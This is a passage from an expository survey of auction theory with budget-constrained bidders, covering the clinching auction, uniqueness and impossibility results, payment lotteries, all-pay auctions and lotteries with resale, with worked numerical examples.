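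Roughgarden proves truthfulness by comparing two runs of the auction in which the other bidders make the same reports. In one, a bidder reports her true value $v_i$, and in the other she reports something lower. The two runs are identical until the price reaches the lower report. After that, by leaving early she can only lose units that she could have clinched for less than they are worth to her. If she instead reports a value above $v_i$, the runs are identical until the price reaches $v_i$, and after that she can only add units that cost more than they are worth to her. She can therefore do no better than report $v_i$.

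An honest bidder never pays more than her value for a unit and never demands more than she can afford, so the auction is also individually rational. The proof would fail if bidders had to report their budgets, because a false budget would change a bidder's demand from the start, not just when she leaves.

### Why nobody can resell

To pass the no-resale test, the auctioneer must sell every unit. Clinching reduces supply and the buyer's demand by the same number of units, so only a price rise can close the gap between demand and supply. If a price rise takes demand below supply, some bidders have just reached their value or budget limit. The last step offers the leftover units to those bidders, who can buy at the current price without a loss.

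Dobzinski and colleagues must still show that no higher-value bidder has enough money to buy a unit from someone who holds one. They look at the price $p$ at which some bidder $j$ clinched her last unit. By the clinching rule, the other bidders demanded exactly as many units at $p$ as were left after that sale. The auctioneer later sold all of these units to the other bidders. Since nobody's demand rises with the price, each of those bidders must have received exactly what she demanded at $p$.

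A bidder $i$ who values the good more than $j$ does was still in the auction at $p$. She bought as many units as her money would have bought at that price and paid at least $p$ for each, so she has at most $p$ left. But $j$ was willing to buy at $p$, so $j$ values a unit at more than $p$ and will not sell for what $i$ can offer. When $j$ gets her last unit in the final step of the auction, the order in which the auctioneer serves the remaining bidders leads to the same conclusion.

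### A formula for two bidders

For a divisible good, the auctioneer sells continuously, and the outcome is usually hard to write down. Dobzinski and colleagues find an exact formula for the outcome with two bidders who each have a budget of 1. Let $v$ be the lower of the two bidders' values.

While the price is below 1, each bidder can afford the whole good, so neither can clinch any of it. If $v \le 1$, the low bidder leaves at $v$ and the high bidder buys everything for $v$, as in a second-price auction.

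If $v > 1$, both bidders start to clinch when the price passes 1. Up to the point where one of them leaves, their positions are the same. Let $q(p)$ be the amount each has clinched by the time the price reaches $p$, and $b(p)$ the money each has left. Each demands $b(p)/p$, and continuous clinching keeps this equal to the unsold supply, since each bidder takes whatever the other can no longer afford. Each also pays the current price for what she clinches. Hence

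$$\frac{b(p)}{p} = 1 - 2q(p) \qquad\text{and}\qquad b'(p) = -p\,q'(p).$$

Call the unsold supply $S = 1 - 2q$, so that $b = pS$ and $q' = -S'/2$. The second equation becomes $S + pS' = pS'/2$, or $S' = -2S/p$. Since the whole good is unsold when the price is 1, the solution is $S = 1/p^2$, which gives

$$q(p) = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2p^2}, \qquad b(p) = \frac1p.$$

At price $v$ the low bidder leaves. The high bidder buys the remaining $1/v^2$ at a price of $v$ per unit, which costs $1/v$, exactly the money she has left. The final outcome is

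$$x_{\text{low}} = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2v^2}, \quad p_{\text{low}} = 1 - \frac1v, \qquad x_{\text{high}} = \frac12 + \frac{1}{2v^2}, \quad p_{\text{high}} = 1.$$

If the lower value is 2, the low bidder gets 3/8 of the good for 1/2 and the high bidder gets 5/8 for 1. If it is 10, the low bidder gets 49.5 per cent for 0.9 and the high bidder gets 50.5 per cent for 1. The exact size of the higher value makes no difference. As the lower value rises, the outcome approaches the equal split of the proportional share auction.

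With two bidders and equal public budgets, the clinching auction always gives the high bidder at least half of the supply, so total value is at least half of the maximum. No truthful auction can guarantee more in this setting. A free lottery guarantees the same share of the maximum, but the clinching auction also rules out profitable resale.

This changes when budgets are very unequal. Suppose bidder 1 has a budget of 1 and bidder 2 has unlimited money. Above a price of 1, bidder 1 can afford only $1/p$ of the good, and bidder 2 clinches the rest as the price rises. If bidder 2 has the lower value, she leaves when the price reaches $v_2$, having clinched $1 - 1/v_2$ of the good and paid $\ln v_2$. Bidder 1 then spends her whole budget on the remaining $1/v_2$. With $v_2 = 100$ and $v_1 = 1{,}000{,}000$, bidder 1 gets 1 per cent of the good. Total value is then about 1 per cent of the maximum,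 while the free lottery would achieve half the maximum on average. The outcome is still Pareto optimal, because bidder 1 has no money left to buy more of the good from bidder 2.

In-between cases combine the two patterns. If bidder 1 has a budget of 1 and bidder 2 has a larger budget $b_2$, only bidder 2 clinches until the price reaches $e^{b_2 - 1}$. Bidder 2 then has 1 left, and the two share the remaining supply as equals until one leaves. Bhattacharya and colleagues find a similar pattern with more bidders, in which only those with the most money left get any of the good. They describe the auction as a continuous process that has a closed formula only in special cases.

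Pareto optimality takes the auctioneer's revenue into account but does not require it to be high. Dobzinski and colleagues therefore compare the clinching auction's revenue with that of a monopolist who knows every value and budget but must charge everyone the same price per unit. Let $p^*$ be her best price and $\beta$ the largest share of her sales that goes to one bidder. For a divisible good, the clinching auction earns at least $1 - \beta$ of her revenue. If ten bidders buy equal amounts from her, for example, the auction earns at least 90 per cent as much as she does. The bound holds because any bidder's rivals demand at least a fraction $1 - \beta$ of the supply at $p^*$. At the lower price $(1-\beta)p^*$, the rivals could buy the whole supply with the same money, so nobody can clinch before the price gets that high. With $m$ indivisible units and $n$ bidders, the bound is multiplied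 by $m/(m+n)$.

The auctioneer can also run the auction without knowing how much she will have to sell, which matters for web advertising, where page views arrive over time. In *Clinching Auctions with Online Supply*, Goel, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2012) prove that when more of a divisible good arrives, she can move to the clinching outcome for the larger supply solely by adding to what each bidder has already received and paid.

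### The only auction that qualifies

Many allocation rules are Pareto optimal under budgets, and many auctions are truthful, but Dobzinski and colleagues prove that only one auction for two bidders is both. If the budgets are public and generic, in a sense explained below, then any deterministic auction of $m$ identical units that is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal, and makes no positive transfers, has the same outcome as the clinching auction whenever the two bidders' values differ. Without budgets, Pareto optimality alone would determine the allocation.

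Budgets are "generic" if they never lead to a tie. Suppose the bidders take the units one at a time, and whoever takes a unit pays the other's remaining budget divided by the number of units still unsold. The two remaining budgets must never be equal, whatever order the bidders take the units in. With three units, budgets of 1 and 4/3 fail this condition. If bidder 2 takes the first unit for 1/3, both have 1 left, and the auctioneer could break the tie either way. A tiny change to either budget would avoid this.

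The proof is by induction on the number of units. Let bidder 1 have the smaller budget, $b_1$. With a single unit, the only candidate is a second-price auction on the smaller of each bidder's value and budget. The important case is when both values exceed $b_1$. If bidder 1's value is only slightly above $b_1$, bidder 2 must win, because otherwise bidder 2 could buy the unit from bidder 1 at a profit. If bidder 1 could win by reporting a higher value, she would pay at most $b_1$. She would then make that report even when her true value was only slightly above $b_1$, and the auction would not be truthful. Bidder 2 must therefore win whatever bidder 1 reports.

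With $m$ units, there are two cases. If the lower value is at most $b_1/m$, budgets have no effect, and the higher-value bidder must get everything and pay the lower value for each unit. If both values are above $b_1/m$, Dobzinski and colleagues show that bidder 2 must get at least one unit and that a bidder who wins any units must pay at least $b_1/m$ for each. They then set aside one of bidder 2's units and a payment of $b_1/m$, which leaves an auction of $m-1$ units with budgets $b_1$ and $b_2 - b_1/m$. They check that this smaller auction has all the required properties, so if only one such auction exists for $m-1$ units, only one can exist for $m$.

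The prices in the earlier example with two bidders follow this pattern. The units sold for 1/3, 5/12 and 7/12, and each price is the smaller remaining budget divided by the number of unsold units.

A divisible good has no units to remove one by one, so Dobzinski and colleagues use a different proof for two bidders with equal public budgets. They add the requirement of anonymity, which means that if the bidders swap values they also swap outcomes. When both values exceed the budget of 1, they show that the high bidder must spend her whole budget, so the outcome depends only on the lower value $t$. Let the low bidder get $q(t)$ and pay $p(t)$. Truthfulness links the payment to the allocation, and a bidder whose value equals her rival's must be indifferent between the low and the high position:

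$$p(t) = t\,q(t) - \int_1^t q(s)\,ds, \qquad t\,q(t) - p(t) = t\,(1 - q(t)) - 1.$$

The only solution is $q(t) = \frac12 - \frac{1}{2t^2}$ and $p(t) = 1 - \frac1t$, the same formula that the rising price produced.

This uniqueness holds only if the auction must work for all values. If the auctioneer knew that both values were at least 4, she could instead use the proportional share auction, which is also truthful and Pareto optimal in that range but charges the low bidder more. The general theorem for indivisible units also covers only two bidders, although later papers often leave out that restriction. *Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities on Budgets* (2025), for example, describes the clinching auction as the only mechanism that is truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal.

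Roughgarden considers the uniqueness result strong support for the clinching auction, which many researchers already believed to be the right one. He is less sure that the result justifies Pareto optimality as a goal, which he regards as neither always necessary nor always sufficient for a good auction. For instance, an auctioneer who knows how values are distributed and maximises expected total value may use an auction that is not Pareto optimal.

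## Where Pareto optimality is out of reach too

Dobzinski and colleagues prove that the clinching auction is unique mainly to show that, when budgets are private, no deterministic auction of two or more identical units can be truthful, individually rational and Pareto optimal without positive transfers. In this setting, Pareto optimality faces the same kind of obstacle as welfare maximisation. Anyone who prefers Pareto optimality because a truthful auction can achieve it therefore has to specify the settings where this is true.

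Baisa (2018), in *An Efficient Auction for Budget Constrained Bidders with Multi-dimensional Types*, points out that budgets are often private because only the bidder knows how much credit she can get. He cites a firm that valued a licence at 85 million dollars but could finance a bid of only 65 million. Dobzinski and colleagues do not claim that either public or private budgets are the more realistic assumption, and they regard the clinching auction as a useful positive result for public budgets.

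### How a bidder gains by overstating her budget

Suppose an auctioneer sells two units by the clinching auction and asks bidders for their budgets as well as their values. Bidder 1 values each unit at 10 and has a budget of 1. Bidder 2 values each unit at 20 and has a budget of 1.4. Their values are so high that only their budgets limit what they demand.

| | Bidder 1 reports a budget of 1 | Bidder 1 reports a budget of 1.1 |
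|---|---|---|
| Price bidder 2 pays for the first unit | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Money bidder 2 has left | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Price bidder 1 pays for the second unit | 0.90 | 0.85 |

If bidder 1 reports her budget honestly, she can no longer afford both units once the price passes 0.5, so bidder 2 clinches one. Bidder 2 then competes for the other until the price reaches 0.9, which is all the money she has left, and bidder 1 gets it for 0.9. If bidder 1 claims a budget of 1.1, she appears able to afford both units until the price reaches 0.55. Bidder 2 then pays 0.05 more for the first unit and has 0.05 less to spend on the second, so bidder 1 gets the second for 0.85, which is within her true budget.

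No other Pareto-optimal auction avoids this problem. Suppose one were truthful when budgets are private. A bidder who cannot gain by misreporting her value and budget together cannot gain by misreporting her value alone, so the auction would also be truthful if budgets were public. By the uniqueness theorem, its outcome would then match the clinching auction's for any generic pair of budgets, including both pairs in the table. Bidder 1 would therefore pay 0.9 if she is honest and 0.85 if she lies, which contradicts the assumption that the auction is truthful.

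The same trick works with any number of units $m \ge 2$. Let bidder 1 have a budget of 1, and let bidder 2 have a budget of

$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m - \delta$$

for some small $\delta$. Bidder 2 buys $m-1$ units at prices of $1/m$, $1/(m-1)$ and so on up to $1/2$, which leaves her with $1 - \delta$, and bidder 1 pays that much for the last unit. If bidder 1 overstates her budget by a fraction $\varepsilon$, all the earlier prices rise by the same fraction and the last price falls. More bidders do not help either. An auction that worked for $n$ bidders would also work for two, because the auctioneer could add $n-2$ imaginary bidders with no money and no interest in the good.

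The problem disappears with a single indivisible unit, because there is no earlier unit whose price a bidder could push up to use up her rival's budget. A second-price auction that takes the smaller of each bidder's value and budget as her bid is Pareto optimal, and it is truthful even when budgets are private.

For a divisible good, Dobzinski and colleagues prove a similar impossibility for deterministic auctions that are also anonymous. Their proof needs only the formula for two bidders with equal budgets. Suppose bidder 1 values the good at 2 and bidder 2 values it at 2.1.

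- If both budgets are 1, bidder 2 gets 5/8 of the good for 1 and gains about 0.31.
- If bidder 2's budget is 1.9 and bidder 1's is still 1, the auction must give bidder 2 the whole good. If bidder 1 got any of it, Pareto optimality would require bidder 2 to spend all 1.9. She would then gain less than 0.2 and would do better to claim a budget of 1.
- But then bidder 1 gets nothing if she is honest. If she claims a budget of 1.9 too, the formula gives her just under 5 per cent of the good for 0.095, slightly less than it is worth to her.

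Whatever the auctioneer does when the budgets are 1 and 1.9, one of the bidders has a reason to lie.

### Bidders who want only one item

The manipulation works only if buying one unit weakens a rival who then competes for another. This cannot happen when every bidder wants only one item. Dobzinski and colleagues list several truthful and Pareto-optimal auctions for this case, including one by Aggarwal and others that extends a classical ascending auction. Fiat and colleagues note that this auction is truthful about budgets as well as values, but that it has little bearing on advertising, where a bidder usually wants many slots.

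For identical units with a constant value, a truthful and Pareto-optimal auction exists as long as the auctioneer knows the budgets, whether they are zero, limited or unlimited. The size of the budgets therefore does not cause the impossibility.

### Eliciting budgets with a lottery

The theorem applies to deterministic auctions, and Bhattacharya and colleagues avoid it for a divisible good by making payments random. Their main step is to prove that a bidder in the clinching auction never gains by understating her budget, so the auctioneer only has to deter bidders from overstating theirs.

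She runs the clinching auction on the reported values and budgets and keeps its allocation. If bidder $i$ reports a budget of $B_i$ and the clinching auction would charge her $P_i$, the auctioneer instead charges her

$$\begin{cases} B_i & \text{with probability } P_i/B_i,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1 - P_i/B_i.\end{cases}$$

The expected payment is still $P_i$, but a bidder who overstates her budget and wins anything now risks having to pay more than she has, and with a hard budget no gain can make up for that. The outcome also passes the no-resale test whatever the draw. The test requires some bidders to have spent their whole budgets, and these bidders always do, because for them $P_i = B_i$.

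The lottery can leave an honest bidder worse off than if she had stayed away. In the earlier case of two bidders with budgets of 1 and a lower value of 2, the low bidder gets 3/8 of the good, worth 0.75 to her, for an average payment of 0.5. She pays either nothing or 1, with equal probability, and loses 0.25 if she pays 1. Truthfulness and individual rationality therefore hold only on average. Bhattacharya and colleagues reply that the randomness is small because it affects only one bidder's payment. Baisa objects that auctioneers rarely use such lotteries.

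The lottery also depends on overspending being infinitely bad. If the harm were finite, a bidder might accept a small risk of overspending. For such cases, Bhattacharya and colleagues suggest asking bidders for proof of funds, such as a bank statement. Bidders then cannot overstate their budgets and have no reason to understate them, so the ordinary clinching auction works without a lottery.

With indivisible units, however, a bidder can gain even by understating her budget. Bhattacharya and colleagues give an example with four units and three bidders who all value a unit at 3 and have budgets of 6, 5 and 4. If everyone is honest, bidders 1 and 2 clinch one unit each at a price of 2, and nobody clinches again until the price reaches 3, when bidder 3 gains nothing from a unit. If bidder 3 instead claims a budget of 3, bidder 1 clinches her first unit earlier, at 5/3, and bidder 2 clinches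 hers later, at 13/6. This leaves bidder 2 with 17/6 instead of 3. She can't afford another unit once the price passes 17/6, so bidder 3 gets a unit at that price, a gain of 1/6.

Bhattacharya and colleagues avoid this by auctioning the units as if they were one divisible good and then raffling them off as a single lot, where each bidder's chance of winning equals her share of the divisible good. Dobzinski and colleagues nevertheless call it an open question whether a randomised auction of indivisible units can satisfy a suitable version of their requirements.

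Whether Pareto optimality is achievable depends partly on how it is defined for lotteries. In *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets*, Colini-Baldeschi, Henzinger and colleagues (2011) consider a single item and two bidders. Bidder 1 values the item at 1 and has a budget of 1, while bidder 2 values it at 2 but has a budget of only 0.5. Selling the item to bidder 1 for 1 is Pareto optimal if lotteries are excluded, because bidder 2 cannot pay bidder 1 what the item is worth to her. If instead both bidders pay 0.5 and a coin toss decides who gets the item, bidder 1 still gains nothing on average and revenue is still 1, but bidder 2's expected gain rises from zero to 0.5. The sale to bidder 1 is therefore not Pareto optimal when lotteries are allowed.

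The lottery for indivisible units passes both versions of the test because its expected shares and payments equal those of the clinching auction for a divisible good. It therefore seems to settle the open question if truthfulness and individual rationality need only hold on average.

### More complicated goods

Even when the auctioneer knows every budget, Pareto optimality cannot be achieved for many kinds of goods and preferences. The table lists the main cases, all with public budgets.

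| Goods and preferences | Private information | Is a truthful, Pareto-optimal auction possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Identical units, each worth the same to a bidder | Value per unit | Yes |
| Different items, where a bidder wants some of them and values those equally | Value per item | Yes |
| The same | Value per item and which items she wants | No |
| Different items, with a separate value for each | All values | No |
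| Quantities under polymatroid constraints (defined below) | Value per unit | Yes |
| Quantities under arbitrary linear constraints | Value per unit | Not in general |
| Identical units with diminishing values | Value of each further unit | No |

Fiat and colleagues prove the positive result when the items differ. At each price, the auctioneer looks for a way to sell every unsold item to someone who wants it and can afford it, while giving bidder $i$ as few items as possible. Bidder $i$ clinches the items she cannot sell to anyone else. Adding up the rivals' demand is no longer enough, because rivals with plenty of money might not want the items that are left.

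This works only if the auctioneer knows which items each bidder wants. In an example from Fiat and colleagues, two items are for sale. Bidder 1 has a value of 10 and a budget of 4, and bidder 2 has a value of 11 and a budget of 5. If both bidders want both items, the items are in effect identical units, so the outcome must be the same as in the clinching auction. Each bidder gets one item, and bidder 1 pays 3 and bidder 2 pays 2.

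Suppose bidder 1 actually wants only one of the items. If she says so, bidder 2 must get both, because the bidder with the larger budget has to win when both values exceed the smaller budget, as in the uniqueness proof for a single unit. But if bidder 1 claims to want both items, she can win one for 3. If it is the one she wants at least half the time, she gains at least 2 on average. Separate private values for each item lead to the same problem, because a bidder can report a value of zero for an item she doesn't want.

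Goel and colleagues generalise the positive results to limits on how the auctioneer can divide quantities among bidders. In search advertising, for example, if the top position on a page brings 100 clicks and the second brings 60, no advertiser can get more than 100 clicks and no two can get more than 160 between them. Such constraints form a polymatroid if every group of bidders has a cap on its total, and if adding a bidder to a group never lowers the cap and raises it by no more than adding her to a smaller group inside it would.

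Under such constraints, a bidder clinches the largest quantity that the auctioneer can give her without removing any option for the others. Goel and colleagues prove that this auction is truthful and Pareto optimal for every polymatroid. Their result covers identical units, the model of Fiat and colleagues, and search advertising with several keywords and positions per keyword. In related work on supply that arrives over time, Goel and colleagues also assume public budgets but note that the payment lottery could elicit private budgets when the units are identical.

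The result does not extend to all linear constraints. Goel and colleagues give a counterexample with two bidders who each have a budget of 1, where the quantities must satisfy

$$2x_1 + x_2 \le 6 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 + 2x_2 \le 6.$$

Under a polymatroid, bidders can trade units one for one. Here, starting from two units each, bidder 2 can get a third unit only if bidder 1 gives up both of hers. Goel and colleagues work out what the auction must do at low values, where neither budget runs out, and then use truthfulness to extend this to higher values. They find that if bidder 1's value is between about 0.62 and 0.67, each bidder must get two units however high bidder 2's value is. Bidder 2 then pays less than 0.67. Once her value is more than twice bidder 1's, she wants to buy more from bidder 1 and has money left to do so, so the outcome is not Pareto optimal. However, they also show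 that if only one of two bidders has a budget limit, a suitable auction exists for any constraints of this kind.

### Diminishing values

Ausubel designed the original clinching auction for bidders who value each additional unit less than the one before, and many researchers expected the version with budgets to work for them too. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues, for indivisible units, and Goel and colleagues, for a divisible good, independently proved that no auction can work for such bidders when they have budgets.

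The counterexample by Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues has two units and two bidders. Bidder 1 values each unit at 5 and has a budget of 3. Bidder 2 values her first unit at 2 and her second at 1, and has a budget of 11. The two units together are worth 3 to bidder 2, which equals bidder 1's budget, so truthfulness and Pareto optimality require that bidder 1 get both. But if bidder 2 claims that a second unit is also worth 2 to her, each bidder's reported value per unit is constant and the uniqueness theorem applies. Each bidder then gets one unit, and bidder 2 pays 1.5 for a unit worth 2 to her, so she gains by overstating the value of a second unit that she doesn't receive.

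In a second example, from Goel and colleagues, a bidder overstates her value to use up her rival's budget, even though the auctioneer knows that budget. Two units of a divisible good are for sale. Bidder 1 has unlimited money and values her first unit at 4 and a second at 1. Bidder 2 values each unit at 3 and has a budget of 4. If both are honest, a natural extension of the clinching auction gives each of them one unit, and bidder 1 pays 3 while bidder 2 pays 1. If bidder 1 claims that her second unit is worth 2, bidder 2 pays 2 for her unit and has only 2 left. Bidder 2 then can't afford all of the other unit once the price rises above 2, so bidder 1 gets it for about 2.81 instead of 3.

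*Multi-Unit Auction with Diminishing Marginal Valuations and Capacities* (Colini Baldeschi, Leonardi and Schäfer, 2011) claims the opposite, that a version of the clinching auction is truthful and Pareto optimal for diminishing values and public budgets. In its model, the auctioneer has several copies of each item and a bidder can have at most one copy of each. If there is only one copy of each item, this is the same as selling identical units, so the two-unit counterexample contradicts the claim. The counterexample does not directly cover items with several copies. Two of the paper's three authors also worked on the impossibility proof.

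Limits on how many slots a bidder can have do not by themselves rule out Pareto optimality. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues construct truthful and Pareto-optimal auctions for advertising slots with such limits, provided that each bidder has a constant value per click and a public budget. The auction is deterministic if the slots are divisible, but uses a lottery and is truthful on average if they are indivisible and bring different numbers of clicks.

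### Relaxing the requirements

Hafalir, Ravi and Sayedi (2012), in *A near Pareto optimal auction with budget constraints*, assume that budgets are private and give up truthfulness. Their auction sells a divisible good and ranks bidders by reported value. The top bidders (full winners) spend their whole budgets, the next bidder (the partial winner) may spend only part of hers, and the rest (losers) get nothing.

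As in Vickrey's auction, winners pay according to the values of the bidders they displace. A full winner first pays the partial winner's value per unit, until she has spent as much as the partial winner leaves unspent. She then pays the highest loser's value per unit, up to that loser's budget, and so on down the list. The partial winner starts at the highest loser's value. The auctioneer chooses the dividing line to sell exactly the whole good.

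Suppose three bidders have values of 10, 2 and 1 and budgets of 1 each. Bidder 1 spends 2/3 at a price of 2 per unit and 1/3 at a price of 1, which buys her 2/3 of the good. Bidder 2 spends 1/3 at a price of 1 and gets the rest. This is Pareto optimal, but bidder 2 could do better by claiming a budget of 2. Bidder 1 would then have to spend her whole budget at a price of 2, which would buy only half of the good. Bidder 2 would get the other half for 1/2, raising her gain from 1/3 to 1/2.

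Hafalir and colleagues show that such lies do limited damage. A bidder never gains by understating her value, her budget or both, and profitable lies tend to raise revenue, in this example from 4/3 to 3/2. In any ex-post Nash equilibrium, where no bidder would want to change her report even after seeing everyone else's, every full winner has a higher value than every loser. This guarantee doesn't cover the partial winner, so they call the auction only "near" Pareto optimal.

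Baisa achieves full Pareto optimality with private budgets by using a weaker notion of truthfulness. In his auction, bidders report their values and budgets, and the auctioneer runs the clinching auction for a divisible good on their behalf. A bidder can sometimes gain by lying. If bidder 1 has a value of 3/4 and a budget of 2/3, and bidder 2 has a value of 1 and a budget of 1/2, bidder 1 gains slightly by claiming a budget of 3/4. But she can be sure of this only if she knows what bidder 2 will report. If bidder 2 instead reported a value and budget of 8/11, the same lie would win bidder 1 the whole good for 8/11, which is more than her budget.

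Baisa assumes that every bidder thinks any combination of rivals' values and budgets is possible, though bidders may disagree about how likely each one is. He then eliminates bad strategies in two rounds. The first removes reports that are never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, such as an overstated value. In the second, each bidder expects her rivals to avoid such reports. Overstating her budget then risks a payment she cannot make, and reporting honestly is the only reasonable strategy left.

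This approach resembles the payment lottery, except that the risk comes from the bidder's uncertainty about her rivals rather than from a random draw by the auctioneer. An honest bidder therefore never pays more than her share is worth to her. Baisa finds similar results when overspending is very bad but not infinitely bad. But the deterrent depends on bidders not knowing too much about each other, because a bidder who knew her rival's value and budget before the auction could again work out whether it was safe to lie.

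## The case for keeping welfare and accepting a second best

Baisa's auction works because bidders do not know each other's values and budgets. Economists who keep total value as the goal rely on the same uncertainty. They assume that everyone knows how likely each value is, require truthful reporting to be best only on average, and judge an auction by its expected welfare instead of its worst case. Maskin calls an auction constrained efficient if no other auction has higher expected welfare, given the bidders' incentives, their budgets and a ban on paying bidders. Economists also call this the second best, where the first best is the highest total value possible without incentive or budget constraints.

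Since the impossibility theorem is about the worst case, a designer who knows the distribution can try to make the losses fall on combinations of values that are rare or where little is at stake.

### Why losers should pay

Suppose a bidder has an even chance of winning, and pays 0.4 if she wins and nothing if she loses. Charging her 0.2 in both cases leaves her incentives unchanged, because she cares only about her chance of winning and her average payment. But she now needs a budget of only 0.2 instead of 0.4, because a budget limits the most she might have to pay. Maskin concludes that a constrained-efficient auction can charge each bidder an amount that depends on her value but not on whether she wins. The payment lottery of Bhattacharya and colleagues instead makes payments more variable.

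Let $P(v)$ be the chance of winning for a bidder with value $v$. If a bidder with a value of zero pays nothing, truthfulness fixes everyone else's expected payment:

$$p(v) = v P(v) - \int_0^v P(t)\,dt.$$

In Maskin's earlier example, two buyers each have a budget of 1/4 and a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the asset always goes to the buyer with the higher value, a buyer with value $v$ wins with probability $P(v) = v$ and makes an expected payment of $p(v) = v^2/2$. In a second-price auction, only the winner pays, and the price can be almost $v$, so the budget becomes a problem once $v$ exceeds 1/4. If buyers instead pay $v^2/2$ whether they win or lose, the payment does not reach 1/4 until $v$ is about 0.71.

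The auctioneer cannot separate values all the way up to 0.71, though, because she also has to deal with the buyers above that point. She must pool them, meaning that she treats them all alike. Suppose she pools all values above some threshold $v^*$. A buyer in the pool beats everyone below it and wins half the time against someone else in it, so her chance of winning is $(1+v^*)/2$. Her payment $p$ must leave a buyer exactly at the threshold with no preference between joining the pool and staying just below it:

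$$\frac{1+v^*}{2}\,v^* - p = \frac{(v^*)^2}{2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = \frac{v^*}{2}.$$

With a budget of 1/4, the threshold can be no higher than 1/2. A threshold of 0.71 would require a payment of about 0.35.

The auctioneer can achieve this result with an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder wins, everyone pays what she bid, and a coin toss settles ties. Buyers with values below 1/2 bid $v^2/2$, which is at most 1/8, and buyers with values above 1/2 bid their whole budget of 1/4. The asset can go to the buyer with the lower value only if both values exceed 1/2.

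| Auction | Expected welfare |
|---|---|
| Second-price auction | 458/768 |
| Clinching auction, selling chances of winning | About 481/768 |
| All-pay auction | 496/768 |
| Asset always goes to the higher value | 512/768 |

The figure for the clinching auction follows from the formula for two bidders with equal budgets, and the other figures are Maskin's. The all-pay auction loses about 3 per cent of the maximum, compared with 11 per cent for the second-price auction.

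In this example, the all-pay outcome is also Pareto optimal, because the buyer with the higher value can lose only if she has already spent her whole budget. The all-pay auction does better than the clinching auction by relaxing other requirements. Each buyer must base her bid on her beliefs about her rival, so the auction is not truthful in the strong sense. Individual rationality also holds only on average, because a buyer with a value of 0.4 pays 0.08 even if she loses.

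### Misallocating on purpose

Maskin's auction gives the asset to the highest bidder unless at least two bidders are in the top pool. He concludes that the auctioneer could not do better by pooling some low values too. Pai and Vohra (2008) show in *Optimal Auctions with Financially Constrained Bidders* that this requires an extra condition, that higher values are no more likely than lower ones.

The counterexample has two bidders with budgets of 1/2 and values between 0 and 1, where the likelihood of a value is proportional to its size. Maskin's design would pool values above about 0.82. If the auctioneer also pools all values below some tiny $\varepsilon$, the expected loss is only of the order of $\varepsilon^5$, because this rarely affects the outcome and, when it does, the two values are almost the same. But pooling also gives low-value bidders a better chance of winning, which increases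 the integral in the payment formula and so reduces high-value bidders' payments by $\varepsilon^3/6$. This leaves room in their budgets for the auctioneer to raise the upper threshold and distinguish between more of the high values, for a gain of the order of $\varepsilon^3$. For small enough $\varepsilon$, the gain is larger than the loss.

The condition matters because a pool gives all its members the average chance of winning. If most of them are near the top of the pool, this average is high, so pooling increases the integral. If most are near the bottom, pooling reduces the integral, and high-value bidders would have to pay more.

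In the counterexample, maximising expected welfare conflicts with Pareto optimality. When both values are below $\varepsilon$, the asset may go to the bidder with the lower value even though the other bidder still has enough money to buy it from her. The auctioneer accepts this small, avoidable waste at low values to prevent a larger one at high values, which would not be possible if the auctioneer insisted on Pareto optimality.

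The conflict is sharper when budgets are private. Pai and Vohra study bidders who have one of two budgets, and whose budgets reveal nothing about their values. Low-budget bidders with values above some threshold all spend their whole budget, so the auctioneer cannot tell them apart. The constrained-efficient auction gives high-budget bidders just above this threshold the same chance of winning, although they could pay more for a better one. Pai and Vohra find this surprising in an auction meant to maximise welfare. But the low-budget pool includes bidders with very high values, so the average value in the pool is higher than that of a high-budget bidder just above the threshold, and giving the high-budget bidder priority would lower expected welfare. If the high-budget bidder loses to someone with a lower value, she may have enough money left to buy the good from the winner, in which case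 the outcome is not Pareto optimal.

The published version of *Optimal auctions with financially constrained buyers* (Pai and Vohra, 2014) shows how to run such an auction as a modified all-pay auction. The highest bidder does not always win outright. In the paper's 2008 version, she may need to beat the next bid by a set margin, and otherwise the auctioneer picks the winner at random.

Pai and Vohra also prove that a seller who already uses the revenue-maximising auction cannot earn more by giving bidders money. Paying each bidder $\varepsilon$ relaxes every budget by $\varepsilon$, but raises revenue by no more than the payments cost. Che and colleagues expect that cash would help a designer who wanted to maximise welfare instead.

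### Lotteries with resale

Che and colleagues consider a planner who distributes a good such as land, housing or licences to a large population. Each person wants one unit and privately knows how much she values it and how much wealth she has to spend. The planner may pay some people but must not lose money overall. People who do not receive the good pay nothing. Maskin's auction breaks this last rule, which Che and colleagues support by pointing out that lotteries with entry fees are rare and are illegal in the United States.

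They compare three simple methods. The planner can sell at the market-clearing price, hold a lottery at a lower price and forbid resale, or hold the same lottery and allow resale. Suppose that value and wealth are independent and each is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that there is enough of the good for a quarter of the population, and that the lottery is free.

| Method | Who ends up with the good | Average value per unit |
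|---|---|---|
| Lottery without resale | A random quarter of the population | 0.5 |
| Market | Everyone whose value and wealth both exceed 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Lottery with resale | Everyone whose value and wealth both exceed 0.566, and lottery winners with less wealth whose value exceeds 0.566 | 0.783 |
| First best | Everyone whose value exceeds 0.75 | 0.875 |

In the market, people buy only if their wealth and value are both at least the price $p$, so $(1-p)^2 = 1/4$ and $p = 1/2$. Someone with a value of 0.95 and wealth of 0.4 gets nothing, while someone with a value of 0.55 and wealth of 0.6 gets a unit. A resale market would not change this allocation, because nobody who still wants the good can pay enough to persuade a holder to sell.

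With a free lottery, everyone has a 1/4 chance of winning. At a resale price of $r$, winners with values below $r$ sell, and losers buy if both their value and their wealth exceed $r$. Supply equals demand when

$$\frac14\, r = \frac34\,(1-r)^2,$$

which gives $r \approx 0.566$. Everyone who keeps or buys a unit values it at more than this, so the average value is $(1+r)/2$, or about 0.783. About 22 per cent of the good goes to people with wealth below 0.5, who would get none of it in the market. A winner with a high value and little wealth simply keeps her unit, whereas in a market she would have to find the money to buy one.

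Che and colleagues prove that the lottery with resale beats the market, and the market beats the lottery without resale, whenever every combination of value and wealth is possible, even if the two are correlated. Cutting the lottery price improves the outcome if resale is legal and worsens it if not. Certain increases in wealth inequality make the market perform worse and the free lottery with resale perform better.

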